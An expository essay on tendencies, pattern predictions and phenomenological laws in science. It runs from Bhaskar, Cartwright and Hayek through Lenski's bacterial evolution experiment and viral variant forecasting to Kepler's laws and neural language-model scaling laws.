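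Mill expected the science of human nature to resemble the science of tides. He thought nobody could predict what one person would do, because no two people have had the same experiences, but that predictions about whole nations could be almost certain. Such predictions work when individual differences cancel out. If 10,000 depositors each independently have an even chance of withdrawing their money this month, the share who do will rarely fall outside the range of 49% to 51%. But if they all hear the same rumour about the bank, their decisions are no longer independent, and averaging over 10,000 people removes much less of the uncertainty.

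### Bhaskar's argument from experiments

The British philosopher Roy Bhaskar made tendencies the basis of a general account of science in *A Realist Theory of Science* (1975). His followers call the account critical realism. Its central argument starts from what scientists do in laboratories:

1. Experimenters produce regularities that would not occur without them.
2. They do this by closing a system, so that one cause acts without interference from others.
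3. Scientists use the laws they find this way to explain events outside the laboratory, where the regularities fail.
4. A law is therefore not a regularity. It describes a power that things have, which acts as a tendency even when the usual result does not follow.
5. Outside the laboratory a prediction may fail because of interference rather than because the theory is false, so scientists should judge theories by how well they explain.

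A physicist can pump the air out of a tall glass tube and show that a leaf and a coin fall side by side. Leaves rarely fall this way outdoors. If the law of gravity were only the regularity in the tube, the physicist would have created the law by switching on the pump, and it would not apply to leaves in a park. Bhaskar told Buch Hansen (2005) that scientists use an experiment to try to "get closed access to one specific mechanism", and that this makes sense only if the mechanism also operates after the experiment ends.

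Bhaskar set out three conditions for a system to be closed. First, outside influences must be absent or constant, which the pump achieves by removing the air. Second, the things inside the system must keep the same internal structure, or the same cause will not always have the same effect. A leaf that dries and curls as it falls breaks this condition in ordinary air even if there is no wind. Third, if the system has several parts, they must combine in a constant way. Leaves that sometimes shelter one another and sometimes collide break this condition. A system that fails any of the three is open. The first condition is that nothing outside the system interferes, while the other two help make its rules stable.

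Critics of the step from regularities to powers can reply that laws are still regularities, but the true ones include every cause. For example, whenever a leaf of exactly this shape falls through air moving in exactly this way, it follows this path. Mill believed in such complete laws, since he thought that anyone who knew all the circumstances could in principle calculate the weather at any future time. Bhaskar's argument does not rule these laws out, but it does show that scientists rely on the law of gravity without having the complete law for leaves.

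Duindam (2017) accepts that experimenters must assume an ordered world, but points out that the order might come from the human mind, as Kant thought, rather than from powers in things. A forecaster can leave this question open, because on either view the law of gravity applies to the leaf in the park but does not determine where it will land.

### Economies as open systems

The economist Tony Lawson, in *Clarifying and Developing the ‘Economics and Reality’ Project*, argues that mainstream economists look for regularities between events, although the social world is open. Few economists can close a system with a pump, so they do it on paper. A typical model makes the hours people work depend on their wage:

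hours = b₀ + b₁ × wage + noise

Fleetwood explains in *The Critical Realist Conception of Open and Closed Systems* that the noise term does not make the model open, because under the equation a given wage still leads, on average, to a given number of hours worked. He and Lawson think that if people's responses have no such stable average, the model misrepresents the economy in a way that later refinements cannot fix.

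Other economists reply that every theory has to leave something out. Fleetwood agrees, but distinguishes setting a cause aside temporarily from treating it as if it did not exist. A physicist who works out how the leaf would fall in a vacuum, and then adds the air, has set the air aside temporarily. This is a good way to build an explanation, but a forecaster eventually needs a figure for every cause that matters, including those she set aside.

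Lawson calls the rough patterns that occur in society "demi-regularities". In Fleetwood's example, people sometimes work more when wages rise, but not always. He regards such patterns as normal in society, and counts a system that shows only these as open. More reliable regularities may hold for a while, but he challenges critics to name any that have lasted longer.

A rough pattern can still be enough for a forecast. Suppose that hours worked rise in half of all years, but in 60 percent of years that follow a wage rise. A forecaster who says "60 percent" after each wage rise has an expected Brier score of 0.24, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says "50 percent". Her skill is therefore 0.04. If the frequency after wage rises falls to 40 percent in the next decade and she keeps saying "60 percent", her score worsens to 0.28 and her skill falls to −0.12. Her forecasts can be useful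 despite many exceptions, as long as the frequency of exceptions stays about the same.

Petter Næss, a Norwegian professor of planning and a critical realist, therefore objects to dividing systems into open and closed. He argues that systems are closed to different degrees, and that demi-regularities are real probability distributions rather than artefacts of how researchers describe the world. In his view, societies could not form lasting structures without partial regularities in people's behaviour to build on. Fleetwood presents his own account as the standard critical realist one, but Næss reports that he took some of his wording on probability from Bhaskar's comments on a draft.

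Næss's view fits the record of forecasting better. The Bank of England forecast inflation well in the calm years before the pandemic and badly afterwards. The British economy was open in both periods, so its openness alone cannot explain the difference. Fleetwood defines a closed system as one whose events follow regularities, so he could say that the economy was closed in the calm years. But on that definition, saying that a forecast failed because the system was open only means that the regularity did not hold. Bhaskar's conditions are more useful to forecasters, because they can ask beforehand what might interfere and whether people are likely to change how they behave.

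She can often put a probability on the interference too. If she has recorded where a thousand leaves landed, she can map where the next one is likely to land, and she can improve the map by checking the wind. The map will be less accurate after somebody builds a wall beside the tree, but she can see the wall and widen the range of her forecast.

### Testing a theory that need not predict

If theories do not have to predict, almost no observation can refute a false one. Suppose a villager claims that leaves have a tendency to move towards the river. When a leaf lands on the far side of the road, he says that the wind overcame the tendency. He could give the same explanation for any leaf that does not move towards the river.

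Physicists can answer the villager by dropping leaves in still air, but economists can rarely hold everything else constant. Bhaskar proposed that one theory is better than another if it explains nearly everything the other explains and some important things the other does not. He developed this criterion for the natural sciences, and *Critical realism as a fractal philosophy* (Isaksen, 2024) examines how social scientists could apply it. The criterion does not clearly rule out the villager's theory, since he has an explanation for every leaf.

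Lawson proposes that social scientists look for surprising contrasts. If two halves of a field have given the same yields for years and one half suddenly does better, a farmer can look for whatever changed in that half, without listing everything that affects both. This method still limits which theories are acceptable. If the farmer credits a new drain, yields should also rise where she digs the next one. The villager should be able to show that the wind was blowing away from the river on the days when leaves moved away from it, or that over many days more leaves end up nearer the water than chance would explain. These are predictions, though not of where any particular leaf will land, and they are the kind of test that Douglas asks of an explanation.

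Many critical realists accept this. *Do Realists Predict?* defends the view that they have no special difficulty with predicting events but give prediction a lower status than positivists, who tie scientific knowledge closely to observed regularities. Bhaskar had a reason for lowering its status. According to *Scientific Realism/Anti-Realism Debate* (2025), he distanced himself from philosophers who infer from a theory's success that it is approximately true. Sailors, for example, predicted the tides without understanding them. This is a reason not to treat successful predictions as proof, but it does not excuse a theory whose predictions keep failing when nobody can find what interfered.

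### Cartwright's capacities and nomological machines

The philosopher Nancy Cartwright developed a similar view in *Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement* (1989). She uses the word "capacity" for what a cause can contribute, and one cause may have capacities that work against each other. Her example, taken from the philosopher Germund Hesslow, is the contraceptive pill, which can cause blood clots but also prevents pregnancy, another cause of clots. Whether the pill raises or lowers the number of clots depends on who takes it.

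Suppose that 5 in 10,000 women who are neither pregnant nor on the pill get a blood clot each year, compared with 10 in 10,000 who are on the pill and 30 in 10,000 who are pregnant. Suppose also that the pill prevents every pregnancy.

| Women who would otherwise become pregnant | Clots per 10,000 without the pill | Clots per 10,000 with the pill |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5 | 10 |
| 20% | 10 | 10 |
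| 40% | 15 | 10 |

The pill has the same two capacities in every row. A doctor who knew both perfectly still could not predict whether prescribing the pill would lead to more clots or fewer without knowing how many of the women would otherwise become pregnant. In the middle row, a statistician who compared the two groups would find no difference in clots and might wrongly conclude that the pill has no effect on them.

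In *The Dappled World* (1999), Cartwright argued that reliable regularities come from nomological machines, which are stable arrangements of parts with stable capacities, in surroundings that leave them undisturbed. People build some of these machines, such as the physicist's glass tube, while others, such as the solar system, occur naturally. Cartwright doubted that the laws that hold in such machines hold everywhere else. For example, she thought physicists had no adequate model for a banknote blown around a square in Vienna.

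Here she was more cautious than Bhaskar, who held that the laws found in experiments also operate outside them. Her caution seems excessive for the banknote. Gravity has passed tests in a great many settings, and our inability to calculate the banknote's path is no evidence that gravity has stopped pulling on it. A capacity measured in one state's schools has passed far fewer tests, so it is much more reasonable to ask for evidence that it will work elsewhere.

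### Elster's mechanisms

Jon Elster's *A Plea for Mechanisms* (1998) uses "mechanisms" to mean common patterns of cause and effect in human behaviour that arise under conditions nobody can fully state, or that have uncertain results. They "allow us to explain but not to predict". A person who cannot get something may stop wanting it, or may want it more because it is forbidden. An observer can often tell afterwards which happened, but could not have predicted it. In other cases, two mechanisms operate together and nobody knows which will be stronger. For example, a higher income tax gives people less reason to work an extra hour because they keep less of the pay, but also more reason because they are poorer.

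An observer who can choose between two opposite mechanisms can explain any outcome, so she needs evidence other than the outcome. For example, if the fox has stopped wanting the grapes, he should leave them alone when somebody lowers the branch. Elster thought general laws were better than mechanisms, but social scientists could rarely find them.

Even so, Elster's contrast between explaining and predicting is too sharp. He noted that some children of alcoholics drink heavily like their parents, while others react by not drinking at all. Suppose 10 percent of adults in the general population drink heavily and 20 percent never drink, but both figures are 30 percent among the children of alcoholics. A forecaster can't predict how much a particular child will drink, but if these frequencies stay the same, can predict that only 40 percent of such children will drink moderately, compared with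 70 percent of the general population.

### What a known tendency supports

Someone who knows that gravity pulls on leaves can project that a flat, dry leaf will land near the foot of the tree if the air is still. She can also say what effect a change would have, for example that a leaf will travel further in the same wind if it starts from a higher branch.

Estimates of how much a cause changes an outcome can be much more reliable than forecasts of the outcome itself. Suppose that a fertiliser adds half a tonne of wheat per hectare, and that yields otherwise vary with a standard deviation of one tonne. A farmer who starts using it this year has only a 64 percent chance of a better harvest than last year's, compared with 50 percent if she changes nothing. Knowing the effect exactly gives her forecast a skill of about 0.08. Yet researchers who compare 100 fertilised fields with 100 others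 can measure the effect with a standard error of only 0.14 tonnes, without knowing whether the summer will be wet, because most of the other variation averages out.

This advice assumes that the other causes stay as they were in the trial, and that the fertiliser works equally well whatever those causes are. In the late 1980s researchers in Tennessee randomly assigned young pupils to classes of about 15 or about 22, and those in the smaller classes scored higher. In 1996 California began to pay schools to cut classes from about 30 pupils to 20. Schools across the state needed thousands of extra teachers at once, and many of the people they hired had little experience or lacked full qualifications. The economists Christopher Jepsen and Steven Rivkin found in 2009 that smaller classes had raised scores in California too, but that the inexperienced teachers had offset part of the gain, especially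 in poor districts. The Tennessee trial had correctly shown that smaller classes tend to raise scores, but to forecast the results in California, officials would also have had to work out who would teach the extra classes.

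## Hayek's pattern predictions and the case of evolution

California's officials could have counted the qualified teachers before they paid schools to cut class sizes. But the economist Friedrich Hayek thought that in markets and living things, the facts that determine an outcome are too numerous and scattered for anyone to collect. He concluded that theories of such systems can support only pattern predictions, which describe the kind of outcome to expect. One of his main examples was Darwin's theory of evolution. Biologists have since tested that theory in laboratory flasks and used it to forecast how viruses will evolve.

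### Market equations without numbers

Hayek (1974) imagined a ball game between players of about equal skill in his Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge*. Someone who knew the state of every player's attention, heart and muscles throughout the game could probably predict the result. Nobody can know all of this, but a spectator who knows the rules can still say which kinds of moves to expect and which to rule out.

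Economists are in a similar position with the equations that Léon Walras and Vilfredo Pareto used to describe a whole market. Someone who knew all the numbers in them could calculate every price, but Pareto thought it absurd to suppose that anyone could know them all. Even a market of 100 people and 700 goods has 70,000 quantities to find, one for each combination of person and good, and 699 prices, since one good can serve as money. The answers depend on what each person wants and knows, much of which nobody has ever written down.

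Equations without numbers can still support predictions. Take the market for a single good, such as shoes:

demand = a − bP
supply = c + dP

Here P is the price, and b and d are positive because buyers want less and sellers offer more when the price rises. An economist who knows none of the four numbers cannot calculate the price at which demand equals supply, which is (a − c)/(b + d). Now suppose that the government charges sellers a tax of t pounds a pair. Sellers keep only P − t, so supply becomes c + d(P − t), and the price rises by

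t × d/(b + d).

Since b and d are both positive, this is more than zero and less than t. The economist can therefore predict that a £10 tax will raise the price of shoes by less than £10, and that people will buy fewer pairs.

Statistics cannot always replace the missing facts. Hayek adopted the mathematician Warren Weaver's distinction between unorganized complexity, where the frequencies of different kinds of individual are enough to predict the total, and organized complexity, where the outcome also depends on how the individuals are connected. Ten thousand depositors are a case of unorganized complexity if they decide independently, but of organized complexity if they pass rumours to one another.

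Hayek thought that anyone who had all the facts could easily derive a prediction with a modern computer. He was too optimistic, since weather forecasters collect enormous amounts of data and their errors still grow. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* adds that the theory, as well as the data, may be incomplete. If the equations leave out a variable, nobody will think to measure it, as with the open drain in the bath.

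### How much a prediction rules out

In *Degrees of Explanation* (1955), Hayek argued that predicting the full moon to the second differs only in degree from predicting that the moon will not be full tomorrow. A statement that rules out a single conceivable event is a prediction, because the event might happen. Such a statement can also be useful, for example to a traveller who learns from it that she will find no water on her route. In *Quotation of the Day*, DBx (2017) applies the point to economists. He thinks their most important practical role is to warn the public about what government action cannot achieve.

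*Lesser Degrees of Explanation* puts predictions on a scale from 0, for a statement that rules out nothing, to 1, for one that rules out every event but one. It gives no general way to calculate the values in between, but a rough measure is the share of possible outcomes that the prediction excludes. Suppose that, before hearing any theory, people think the price of shoes could change by anything from a fall of £20 to a rise of £20, with every change equally likely. The economist's prediction of a rise between zero and £10 excludes three-quarters of that range. If she then learns that neither b nor d is more than twice the other, she can narrow the rise to between £3.33 and £6.67, which excludes about 92 percent.

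This measure works only if the excluded outcomes were reasonably likely to begin with. A pattern prediction is worth little if a simple baseline already excludes the same outcomes, as with a forecast of no rain in a desert.

### Twelve populations of bacteria

In "The Theory of Complex Phenomena" (1964), Hayek called natural selection probably the best illustration of a valuable theory that describes a pattern without its details. Scriven had made a similar point about evolution five years earlier, but neither had an experiment that could show how much of evolution repeats itself.

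The biologist Richard Lenski began an evolution experiment in 1988 with twelve identical populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Each lives in a flask with a small amount of glucose. Every day, someone transfers 1 percent of the culture to fresh liquid, where the bacteria multiply a hundredfold in about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations, the laboratory freezes samples of the bacteria, which revive when thawed. To measure fitness, researchers let an evolved population compete with a reference strain in the same flask, then divide the evolved population's growth rate by the reference strain's.

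Darwin's theory predicts that fitness will rise as long as useful mutations keep appearing. Lenski, Wiser and colleagues (2015), in *Sustained fitness gains and variability in fitness trajectories*, ran more than 1,100 competitions with samples from generations 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. They used nine of the populations, because the standard method no longer worked for the other three. In all nine, average fitness was higher at generation 50,000 than at 40,000, and higher still at 60,000. Three measurements can fall in six orders, so nine populations could have produced 6⁹, or about ten million, combinations, and the prediction that all nine would keep rising allowed only one.

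The experiment also tested two formulas that biologists had fitted to the first 50,000 generations. In both, w is fitness relative to the original bacteria and t is the number of generations:

bounded formula: w = 1 + 0.7007t/(t + 4,431)
power law: w = (0.00515t + 1)^0.095

In the first, fitness approaches a ceiling of 1.70. In the second, it rises more and more slowly but has no ceiling.

| Gain in average fitness | Bounded formula | Power law | Observed |
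|---|---|---|---|
| Generations 40,000 to 50,000 | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Generations 50,000 to 60,000 | 0.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| Whole period | 1.3% | 3.9% | 5.1% |

Only the second row tests a forecast of new generations, since the formulas drew on data up to generation 50,000. The power law did better in every row, although over the whole period it was too low by slightly more than chance would easily explain. It also has a theoretical basis, because a model in which useful mutations compete with one another, and each helps less in bacteria that are already fit, produces the same kind of slowing growth in fitness.

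A forecast of rising fitness gives little information about what the bacteria will be like. Fitness here means success in competition, and *The stagnation paradox* points out that the evolved populations produce fewer cells than their ancestor when each grows alone.

### Citrate and the replays

The liquid in the flasks also contains citrate, about twelve molecules for every molecule of glucose. *E. coli* normally cannot feed on citrate when oxygen is present. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, reported that no population could do so for more than 30,000 generations, but that one had evolved the ability by generation 31,500. According to Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, no other population had evolved it some twenty years later.

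The change might have needed one very rare mutation that could have occurred in any population at any time, or it might have depended on earlier mutations that only this population had. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould had imagined rewinding the history of life and letting it run again, and he expected a very different result each time. Lenski's frozen samples let researchers try this on a small scale. They revived bacteria from different dates in the successful population's history and let them evolve again.

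If only a rare mutation mattered, early and late bacteria should have succeeded equally often. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018) summarise the replays in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*. Success was rare, never came from bacteria from before generation 20,000, and was more common among later ones. This is evidence that history mattered. Suppose half the replays had started from early bacteria and ten had succeeded. If the starting date made no difference, the chance that all ten would come from the later half is 1 in 1,024.

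Leon and colleagues then looked for the reason. The first step towards using citrate was a duplication that put a copy of a transporter gene next to a genetic switch that is on when oxygen is present. The transporter brings in citrate by sending out succinate, another nutrient, so at first the cells could use only a little citrate. A second mutation later let the cells take succinate back in, and the population then grew rapidly.

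When Leon and colleagues inserted the switched-on transporter gene into the original bacteria, it seemed to raise fitness by about 1 percent, close to the smallest effect they could measure. The step was probably useful from the start, but better mutations were available. A mutant with a 1 percent advantage doubles its numbers relative to the rest every 100 generations, while a rival with a 10 percent advantage does so every 10 generations and takes over the flask first. Some later mutations made the step harmful. The inserted gene lowered fitness in 11 of 23 later strains, in five of them by more than 20 percent. Bacteria with the first step could survive long enough to acquire the second only after further mutations had removed this harm and competition had slowed.

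Chance and history were therefore both obstacles to a forecast. The twelve populations began with the same genes and the same food, so no measurement of the bacteria in 1988 could have shown which one would evolve to use citrate. In Hayek's account, the difficulty is in gathering particular facts, but many of the facts that mattered here were mutations that had not yet happened.

Changing the conditions can make the same outcome far easier to predict. In 2016 Minnich, Hovde and colleagues grew *E. coli* under conditions that strongly favoured citrate users and obtained dozens of them, some within about twelve generations. They argued that citrate use took so long to evolve in Lenski's flasks because of how his experiment was designed. Their argument is compatible with the replays, which show that the population's history mattered under Lenski's conditions.

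Traits often repeat more reliably than the mutations behind them. *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution* reports that the evolutionary history of some laboratory viruses affected their genes but not their traits. *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* makes a similar case on a much larger scale. For example, two branches of single-celled life independently evolved a rotating tail driven by a motor. Such cases support a forecast that some solution to a common problem will evolve, but not a forecast of when. A list of repeated solutions also leaves out those that evolved only once.

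### Forecasting influenza and coronavirus variants

Vaccine makers need to know which particular viruses will circulate. Influenza escapes immunity by changing haemagglutinin, a surface protein that antibodies recognise. Each February the World Health Organization (WHO) recommends strains for the next northern winter, so that manufacturers have time to produce the vaccine. It must therefore judge which strains will be common most of a year later.

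In *A predictive fitness model for influenza* (2014), Marta Łuksza and Michael Lässig scored groups of related viruses within H3N2, one of the main types of seasonal influenza. A group gained points for mutations in places where antibodies attach and lost points for mutations likely to damage the virus. Using these scores on past data, they correctly identified about nine in ten of the groups that grew over the following year and about three-quarters of those that shrank.

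Individual mutations are harder to forecast. In *Limited Predictability of Amino Acid Substitutions in Seasonal Influenza Viruses* (2021), Pierre Barrat-Charlaix and colleagues found that the best predictor of whether a mutation would take over was how common it already was. A mutation found in 30 percent of viruses took over about 30 percent of the time, even if it had been spreading. This is what would happen without selection, although selection on influenza is strong. Knowing that viruses evolve to escape immunity therefore did little to improve on forecasts based only on how common a mutation was.

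In 2025 Wenxian Shi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published an evaluation of VaxSeer, an AI system that predicts which flu strains will dominate and how well a vaccine would match them. Over ten past seasons, its choices scored better than the WHO's in nine for H3N2 and at least as well in six for H1N1, the other main type. The scores were based on laboratory tests and records of circulating strains, not on how many vaccinated people fell ill, and nobody had to commit to the choices in advance. Choosing in advance is hard. After the WHO made its February 2025 choice, a branch of H3N2 called subclade K spread widely in the second half of the year, and the vaccine matched it poorly. Early British estimates suggested that the vaccine still gave children good protection against needing hospital care and gave adults some protection.

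Forecasts of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, have been accurate over about a month once a variant is spreading. If one variant grows faster than the others by a constant rate s, its share p changes according to

p/(1 − p) at time t = p₀/(1 − p₀) × e^(st),

where p₀ is its share at the start. A variant that makes up 5 percent of infections and has an advantage of 0.1 a day will reach about 51 percent after 30 days and 95 percent after 60. Eslam Abousamra, Marlin Figgins and Trevor Bedford tested a version of this formula for several variants at once, in *Fitness models provide accurate short-term forecasts of SARS-CoV-2 variant frequency* (2024). For countries that sequenced many samples in 2022, its 30-day forecasts had a median error of about 0.6 percentage points and a mean error of about 6 points. The mean is so much larger probably because most variants are rare at any given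 time and easy to forecast, while a few are changing fast.

Forecasters can use the formula without knowing why a variant spreads faster, but it can forecast only variants that someone has already found. In early November 2021 it would have predicted that descendants of Delta would account for all future infections. Omicron, which came from a different branch, replaced them within a few months.

Biologists can make limited predictions about mutations that have not yet appeared. *Learning from prepandemic data to forecast viral escape* (Nicole Thadani and colleagues, 2023) describes EVEscape, a model that learned from related viruses which changes a protein can tolerate. It combined this with the protein's shape to estimate which changes would help the protein avoid antibodies. Using only sequences from before 2020, it predicted the mutations of the pandemic about as well as large laboratory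 experiments did. Its ranking is close to a pattern prediction because it marks many mutations as unlikely without predicting when the likely ones will appear or which of them will combine in one successful variant.

### Whether a pattern prediction can fail

Hayek argued that even predictions as loose as these can be refuted, because they exclude some events, and any of those events would count against the theory. In 1964 he gave the example that the theory of evolution rules out dogs being born without a hind paw because people had cut that paw off their ancestors for generations. The German biologist August Weismann had done a similar experiment in the 1880s. He cut the tails off mice for five generations, and all of their roughly 900 young were born with tails.

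Lenski's experiment refuted a pattern prediction. Biologists often assumed that a population in a constant environment would run out of ways to improve. According to the bounded formula, which put numbers on this assumption, the bacteria at generation 40,000 could improve by only another 4.3 percent, however long they evolved. They gained 5.1 percent in the next 20,000 generations. Chance could explain the difference between 4.3 and 5.1 percent, but the formula predicted a gain of only 1.3 percent by generation 60,000, and chance is a very poor explanation for so large a gap. Fitness could still have a higher limit, but without numbers, the claim that some limit exists would be compatible with any results the laboratory could obtain.

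The prediction about taxes has failed too. In *Sales Taxes and Prices* (1999), Timothy Besley and Harvey Rosen compared the prices of 12 goods in 155 American cities and found that some prices rose by more than the tax. The equations assume many competing sellers, so economists can explain this by supposing that a few firms dominated those markets. Like the villager's explanation about the wind, this one needs its own test, such as checking whether prices rise by more than the tax mainly where there are few sellers.

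Hayek's own theory of unemployment is harder to test. He blamed unemployment on wages and prices that had moved away from the levels at which workers would find jobs and goods would find buyers. He said the theory would be false if wages rose generally, the money supply stayed constant and no unemployment followed. But governments rarely hold the money supply constant, and he admitted in the same lecture that nobody could measure how far wages and prices were from those levels. He also warned that substantial unemployment would return as soon as inflation stopped accelerating. American unemployment reached 9.7 percent in 1982, after the Federal Reserve had forced inflation down. But Hayek had not said when unemployment would rise or by how much, and economists who believed in the Phillips curve, whose policies he was attacking, also expected unemployment to rise when inflation fell.

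## Forecasting from regularities without a mechanism: Kepler's laws to neural scaling laws

In 1619 the astronomer Johannes Kepler published a rule that gives the length of each planet's year to within about one part in two thousand. He wrongly thought a magnetic force from the Sun drove the planets, but the rule works whatever drives them. He could predict accurately without knowing the mechanism, whereas Hayek's economist knew the form of her equations but had no numbers to put into them. Philosophers call a rule like Kepler's a phenomenological law, a regularity fitted to observations without any account of what produces it. AI developers use similar rules to forecast how well a neural network will perform before they pay to train it.

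### Jupiter's year, with and without Newton

Let a be a planet's average distance from the Sun, in units of the Earth's distance, and T the length of its year in Earth years. Kepler's third law is

T² = a³.

Jupiter is 5.203 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so its year should last √(5.203³), or 11.868 Earth years. It actually lasts 11.862, about two days less.

In 1687 Isaac Newton derived the law from his theory of gravity and found that it was incomplete. If M is the mass of the star and m the mass of the planet, both in units of the Sun's mass, then

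T² = a³ ÷ (M + m).

Jupiter has about 1/1,047 of the Sun's mass. Including that mass shortens Jupiter's predicted year to 11.862 Earth years, which removes the error. Newton's theory also covers the planets' pull on one another. In the 1780s Pierre-Simon Laplace used it to show that Saturn makes Jupiter run ahead of schedule and then behind it, over a cycle of about 900 years.

Newton's theory also applies to stars Kepler never studied. A planet at the Earth's distance from a star with half the Sun's mass takes √(1/0.5), or 1.41 years, to complete an orbit. Kepler's formula gives one year. An astronomer who had only Kepler's law could correct it after observing one of that star's planets, but would not know beforehand that it needed correcting.

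Newton's theory also led astronomers to Neptune, which was pulling Uranus off its calculated path. In the 1840s Urbain Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently worked out where the unseen planet had to be, and in September 1846 Johann Galle found it within a degree of Le Verrier's position. Both men took their initial guess at the planet's distance from another phenomenological law, the Titius–Bode rule. It puts the planets beyond Mercury at distances of 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ astronomical units, where n is 0 for Venus, 1 for the Earth and so on. The rule had worked well until then. It gave 19.6 for Uranus, which is at 19.2, and 2.8 for a gap in which astronomers then discovered the asteroid Ceres. For the next planet it gives 38.8, but Neptune is at 30.1. Astronomers knew of no cause behind the rule, so they had no grounds for saying how far it would hold.

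A regularity, like the lodger's rule about the bath, gives good forecasts as long as its causes stay the same. Someone who knows the mechanism can often tell when those causes will change, but only as far as her theory is correct. Le Verrier later attributed Mercury's departure from its predicted path to another unseen planet. Astronomers searched for it for decades, until Einstein explained the departure in 1915 with a new theory of gravity.

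### A network that predicts orbits

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a neural network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law of gravitation. They simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict each planet's next position. On systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position.

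They then trained the network further on examples of the gravitational force on each planet, and had a program search for a formula that reproduced the network's answers. Newton's formula is the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas left out distance. It found Newton's formula every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

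The comparison was somewhat unfair, because a small planet's mass barely affects its path, so the transformer could hardly have worked out the masses from positions. But not knowing the masses would not explain why distance was missing from the formulas.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found a better explanation. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the network began training with no information about which bins were next to each other. It learned a map of space that was too rough for accurate distances. Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead, added noise during training to stop errors from building up, and varied how many past positions the networks could use.

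With only two past positions, the natural way to find the next one is

next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (time step)².

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, so the network has to supply the acceleration, which gravity determines. A network given 100 positions can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues scored how accurately they could read the force and the dimensions of the ellipse from each network's internal numbers, with 1 as a perfect score.

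| Past positions available | Force | Dimensions of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network that fitted ellipses gave the better forecasts. When speed is calculated from two positions, a small error in either one makes the speed wrong, and the predicted position drifts further off at every step. Fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages such errors out.

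Liu and colleagues speculate that a network must represent the force to handle situations unlike its training data. Representing the force may be necessary, but it would not be enough. They gave every star in their simulations the same mass, so even their Newtonian network could not learn that a planet's year is longer around a lighter star.

### A formula for loss

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a lower loss is better. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or 13.5 percent.

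A neural scaling law is a fitted formula that relates this loss to the size of the network, the amount of data or the computing power used in training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that loss falls as a power of each. Doubling the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network, cut the loss by about 5% when data and computing power were plentiful. Some of these trends held across a more than millionfold increase in scale.

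Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, combined size and data in one formula. With the constants that Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later estimated from the same experiments, it is

loss = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first term would remain however large both became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and the third is the loss due to limited data.

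Google DeepMind trained two models, Gopher and Chinchilla, with about the same amount of computation. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters as Gopher and was trained on more than four times as much data.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss that always remains | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Loss from limited size | 0.0503 | 0.0815 |
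| Loss from limited data | 0.1321 | 0.0752 |
| Predicted loss | 1.9996 | 1.9739 |

The formula predicts that Chinchilla will outperform Gopher, which had too little training data to gain much from its extra size. The constants in this calculation were estimated after both models were built, but Hoffmann and colleagues had already reached the same conclusion from experiments on networks of up to about 16 billion parameters. They built Chinchilla to test that conclusion, and the model beat Gopher on most of the tasks they tried.

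### Correcting the advice drawn from the formula

Training a language model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed computing budget has to choose between a larger network and more data. Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any increase in budget on size, while Hoffmann and colleagues advised increasing size and data in equal proportion.

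| With 100 times the computing power | Parameters | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 29 times as many | 3.5 times as much |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 10 times as many | 10 times as much |

For two years developers mostly followed the first recommendation. They built networks of 175 to 530 billion parameters and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens, far fewer than the second recommendation implied.

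Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference in results to how Kaplan's team set the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. Developers normally lower it over the course of training. Kaplan's team used the same long schedule for every network, so the loss they measured partway through was higher than it would have been if the schedule had matched the amount of data used by that point. This made training on small amounts of data look less effective than it was.

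Later work found other causes. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) started from an unadjusted version of Kaplan's result, in which the best network size grows as computation to the power 0.88. Counting the computation in the network's last layer reduced the exponent to 0.70, and correcting the warm-up, a period of small steps at the start of training, reduced it to 0.60. Tuning further settings to each network's size brought it close to Hoffmann's 0.5. The learning-rate schedule mattered little. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) instead attributes the difference to the small size of Kaplan's networks and to leaving out the parameters that represent the vocabulary, which are a large share of a small network.

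One of Hoffmann's fits was wrong too. He and his colleagues had estimated the best split between parameters and training tokens in three ways. Besiroglu and colleagues found that the published constants from the third way implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two implied about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values. The published margins of error were so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team had probably done fewer than 500. The corrected constants also imply about 20 tokens per parameter.

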